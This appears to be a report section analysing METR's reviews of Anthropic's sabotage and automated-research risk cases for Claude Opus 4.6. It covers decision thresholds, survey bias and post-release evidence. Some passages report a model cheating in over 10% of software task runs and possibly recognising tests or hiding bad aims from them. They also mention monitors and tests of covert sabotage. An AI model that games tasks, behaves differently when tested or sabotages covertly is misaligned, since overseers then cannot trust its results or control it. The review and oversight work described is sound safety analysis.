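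METR called the evidence "reasonably complete", meaning that there were few areas where a small amount of further information or investigation from Anthropic could have significantly changed its opinion. METR was informally assessing the value of information by asking whether more evidence would change its mind, and it counted only evidence that Anthropic could supply fairly easily.

The informal rule of stopping when nothing is likely to change the reviewer's verdict ignores how much a changed verdict would save. Suppose an inquiry into the example release has only a 1% chance of changing the verdict, but when it does, it prevents a release that would have caused an average loss of $1 billion. The inquiry is worth $10 million, which is 1% of $1 billion. A reviewer who follows the rule can therefore stop too early when the possible harm is very large.

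METR applied similar reasoning when it considered testing Anthropic's monitors on MALT, METR's own collection of records of AI misbehaviour. After consulting Anthropic's researchers, it decided that the results would probably not be useful, because the monitors were meant to detect different kinds of behaviour. That seems a sensible reason to skip a test, although METR took advice on it from the company under review. METR also suggested that Anthropic identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. A reviewer could then check that evidence first.

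### The two reviews of Claude Opus 4.6

By March 2026 METR had become more critical. It reviewed Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 in about three weeks and asked more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk that the model's own misaligned actions would lead to a catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but it disagreed with the argument on two major points.

One of METR's disagreements with Anthropic concerned Anthropic's tests of whether Opus 4.6 had dangerous aims. METR thought the model might recognise the tests, and noted some mild misbehaviour that the tests had missed. On one of METR's own sets of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 had cheated in more than 10% of runs. METR also objected that Anthropic had very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do by itself, mainly a small survey of its own staff.

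METR said it was "uncertain" about one of Anthropic's four central claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide bad aims from the tests. It still accepted the overall conclusion, partly because people had been using the model for weeks without major incidents or dramatic new abilities coming to light. METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident without that evidence.

Some of METR's objections disappeared, or became less serious, after Anthropic answered them privately. METR marked these in the review, so readers can at least see where its opinion depends on information they can't read. In one private answer, Anthropic disclosed that a test of the model's skill at secret sabotage had methodological problems and had probably overstated that skill. This made METR slightly less worried about the result but slightly more worried that Anthropic's other experiments had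 problems nobody had caught.

METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report, one of the version it first received and one of the revised version. In the second review, METR dropped two significant and six minor issues. It recommended the first review to readers. Publishing both reviews is better than publishing only the final one, because readers can see how good the case was before the reviewer helped to improve it.

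In May, METR published its review of a different argument about the same model. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 and less capable Claude models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating scientific research. It argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and treated this as an early sign of what the model could do in other fields. Because the model had already reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of independent work, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

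METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the survey. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could, within three months and with modest improvements to the software around it, replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 40% had to give the same answer as one who thought it was close to zero, so even a thousand such answers would not show that the chance was near 1%.

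Five of the 16 employees did not choose the lowest answer. Three thought it likely that the model could become such a replacement, and two thought it already possible. Anthropic then messaged those five and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It also reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, and METR considered it more accurate to report this and to say that the other 15 participants put the chance below 50% after the follow-up.

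Following up only with people who gave worrying answers biases a survey even if nobody pressures them. If some employees had chosen the lowest answer by mistake, no one would have found out. METR had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressured anyone, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Employees read in the introduction that Anthropic would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level, and the key question appeared under a label about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR's experiments on how AI affects programmers' productivity had also made it sceptical of people's own estimates of such effects.

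Even a perfect survey would not have completed the argument, because Anthropic had given no explicit reason to think that AI research would be automated before other dangerous kinds of research. AI could also greatly speed up AI research without automating all of it, for example if models ran all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to establish this. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. It agreed because of its own tests of the model, and because the model had been in public use for months without credible reports of it automating any important field of research.

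Despite this, METR graded none of the issues as critical. It said that without the outside evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have raised some issues to "critical" if the answers were inadequate. The grades therefore reflect what METR knows from elsewhere as well as the quality of the argument, so someone who read only the grades would think Anthropic's case was better than METR did.

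### Whether evidence gathered after a release can justify it

Both verdicts on Opus 4.6 relied partly on evidence that did not exist when Anthropic released the model. METR was judging the risk at the time of writing, so it was right to use everything it knew. Whether the release had been justified is a separate question, though a reader could easily take METR's agreement to mean that it had.

Suppose a developer releases the model in the example to everyone at once when there is a 3% chance that it is unsafe. On average this loses $200 million. Several months then pass without visible trouble, which an unsafe model would have had an 80% chance of causing. The chance that the model is unsafe is now about 0.6%, so the developer is justified in keeping it on the market, even though releasing it was a bad decision given the risk at the time.

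If developers made that bet 100 times, about three of the models would be unsafe, and two or three of those would cause visible disasters. A reviewer who arrived months later could honestly describe the 97 or 98 models that hadn't caused one as low-risk. She would approve nearly every release, even though the average bet lost $200 million.

A period without reported problems is also stronger evidence if people would have noticed a problem. If Opus 4.6 had been able to automate a field of research, some of its users would very probably have noticed and told people, so METR's use of this evidence in May seems sound. In March the question was whether the model might commit sabotage. Successful sabotage could easily go unreported, so a few weeks without reported problems are much weaker evidence about it.

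An incident can stay hidden for months. One of the four cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It happened in January, before either review, but the company did not find it in its records until August. This doesn't contradict METR, which was writing about public use and known incidents.

Evidence of this kind also tends to arrive after the developer already has a newer model. METR stated in its May review that its conclusions did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model Anthropic already had. Months of experience with Opus 4.6 were not much help in judging what Mythos Preview could do.

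Evidence from use can justify a release if the developer holds most of the release back until that evidence has been collected, as in a staged release. The first stage must still be a reasonable risk, given the evidence available before it starts.

### The reviews of October and November 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", The Next Web reported. Three METR staff, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), reviewed that part of the company's report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review "relatively lightweight" and say it was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that METR questioned the report's methodology but affirmed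 that the risk was low.

Anthropic could have vetoed that review, as it could the two on Opus 4.6. A veto makes a favourable verdict weaker evidence, because readers might never see an unfavourable one. In the spring, Anthropic had reduced this problem by letting METR announce that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it was never published. METR wrote in both spring reviews that it wanted to limit the company's control to redacting sensitive information.

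METR had much greater access for its 5 November review of the same report's section on automated research. In that review, mentioned earlier, METR rated the risk from the company's mid-July models as low but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a page on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic defining this threshold as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

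These two findings are compatible, because a warning threshold is useful only if a developer reaches it before the risk becomes high. Crossing the threshold should prompt a new review of the safety case without determining its outcome.

It is harder to say what a company should do when it can't tell whether it has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's private estimate of the speed-up was just below two, and according to Brinsa the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". When an estimate is this close, the right response depends on how sure the company must be that it has crossed, so the threshold needs a standard of proof. If a false alarm means a few months of extra precautions and a missed alarm could contribute to a catastrophe, the company should act even when the probability that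 it has crossed is well below 50%.

Ajeya Cotra went further than METR's official review. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes her view that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. She based this on METR's assessment of the company in October, so she was not necessarily disagreeing with METR's more cautious judgement about the mid-July models.

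In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The company's policy allows this because the threshold applies to expected as well as observed acceleration. The filing came five days after METR's review, but that is not evidence that the review prompted it. The filing also does not confirm METR's judgement about the July models, since Anthropic gave a different reason.

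### What a written verdict should record

News reports shorten a verdict to a sentence. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) opens by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago. METR made a narrower judgement about progress on well-specified tasks, with a wide range of uncertainty. A reviewer can't prevent her verdict from being shortened, but she can record enough for someone else to check whether it follows from the evidence.

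For the example release, suppose the model has passed one of the 60% checks, which lowers the chance that it is unsafe to 0.21%. The reviewer could record her verdict like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Accept in stages, on the developer's own servers, starting with a tenth of customers for four weeks |
| Standard | 3.2% for the staged release and 1% for moving to all customers, based on a benefit of $100 million and a loss of $10 billion |
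| Chance of being unsafe | 0.21% |
| Checks made | Review of the developer's argument; one independent test that catches about 60% of unsafe models |
| Checks left out | A second such test, worth at most $7.6 million, because it would cost $7.7 million including a month's delay |
| Remaining doubts | Whether the tests cover the ways customers will use the model; whether four weeks is long enough for problems to appear |
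| Reasons to reopen | A safeguard found switched off; access to new tools; any news about five times as probable from an unsafe model as from a safe one |
| Expiry | Six months, or the next version of the model if that comes sooner |

A reader who disagrees with the loss figure or the value of the second test can use this record to redo the calculation. A reviewer who takes over six months later can use it to see which doubts to examine first.

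METR's reviews already contain much of this. They list what METR asked for and received, and what it could not verify. They also grade each remaining objection and name the models the verdict covers. Anthropic's August report also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

The main omission is a numerical standard, since METR agreed that risks were "low" or "very low" without attaching a probability to either term. This makes its most serious grade, "critical", difficult to check. An issue is critical only if it is likely to change the conclusion, and readers don't know how much the risk would have to rise to change it. Doubts about a survey of 16 people could easily be critical if "very low" means less than one in a million, but might not be if it means less than one in 100.

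METR also limits its verdicts to specific models, without an expiry date. That prevents anyone from applying them to a much stronger successor, but the precautions around a model can change while the model stays the same. A reviewer who sets an expiry date doesn't have to predict which precaution will fail, because the acceptance lapses unless the developer renews the case by then.
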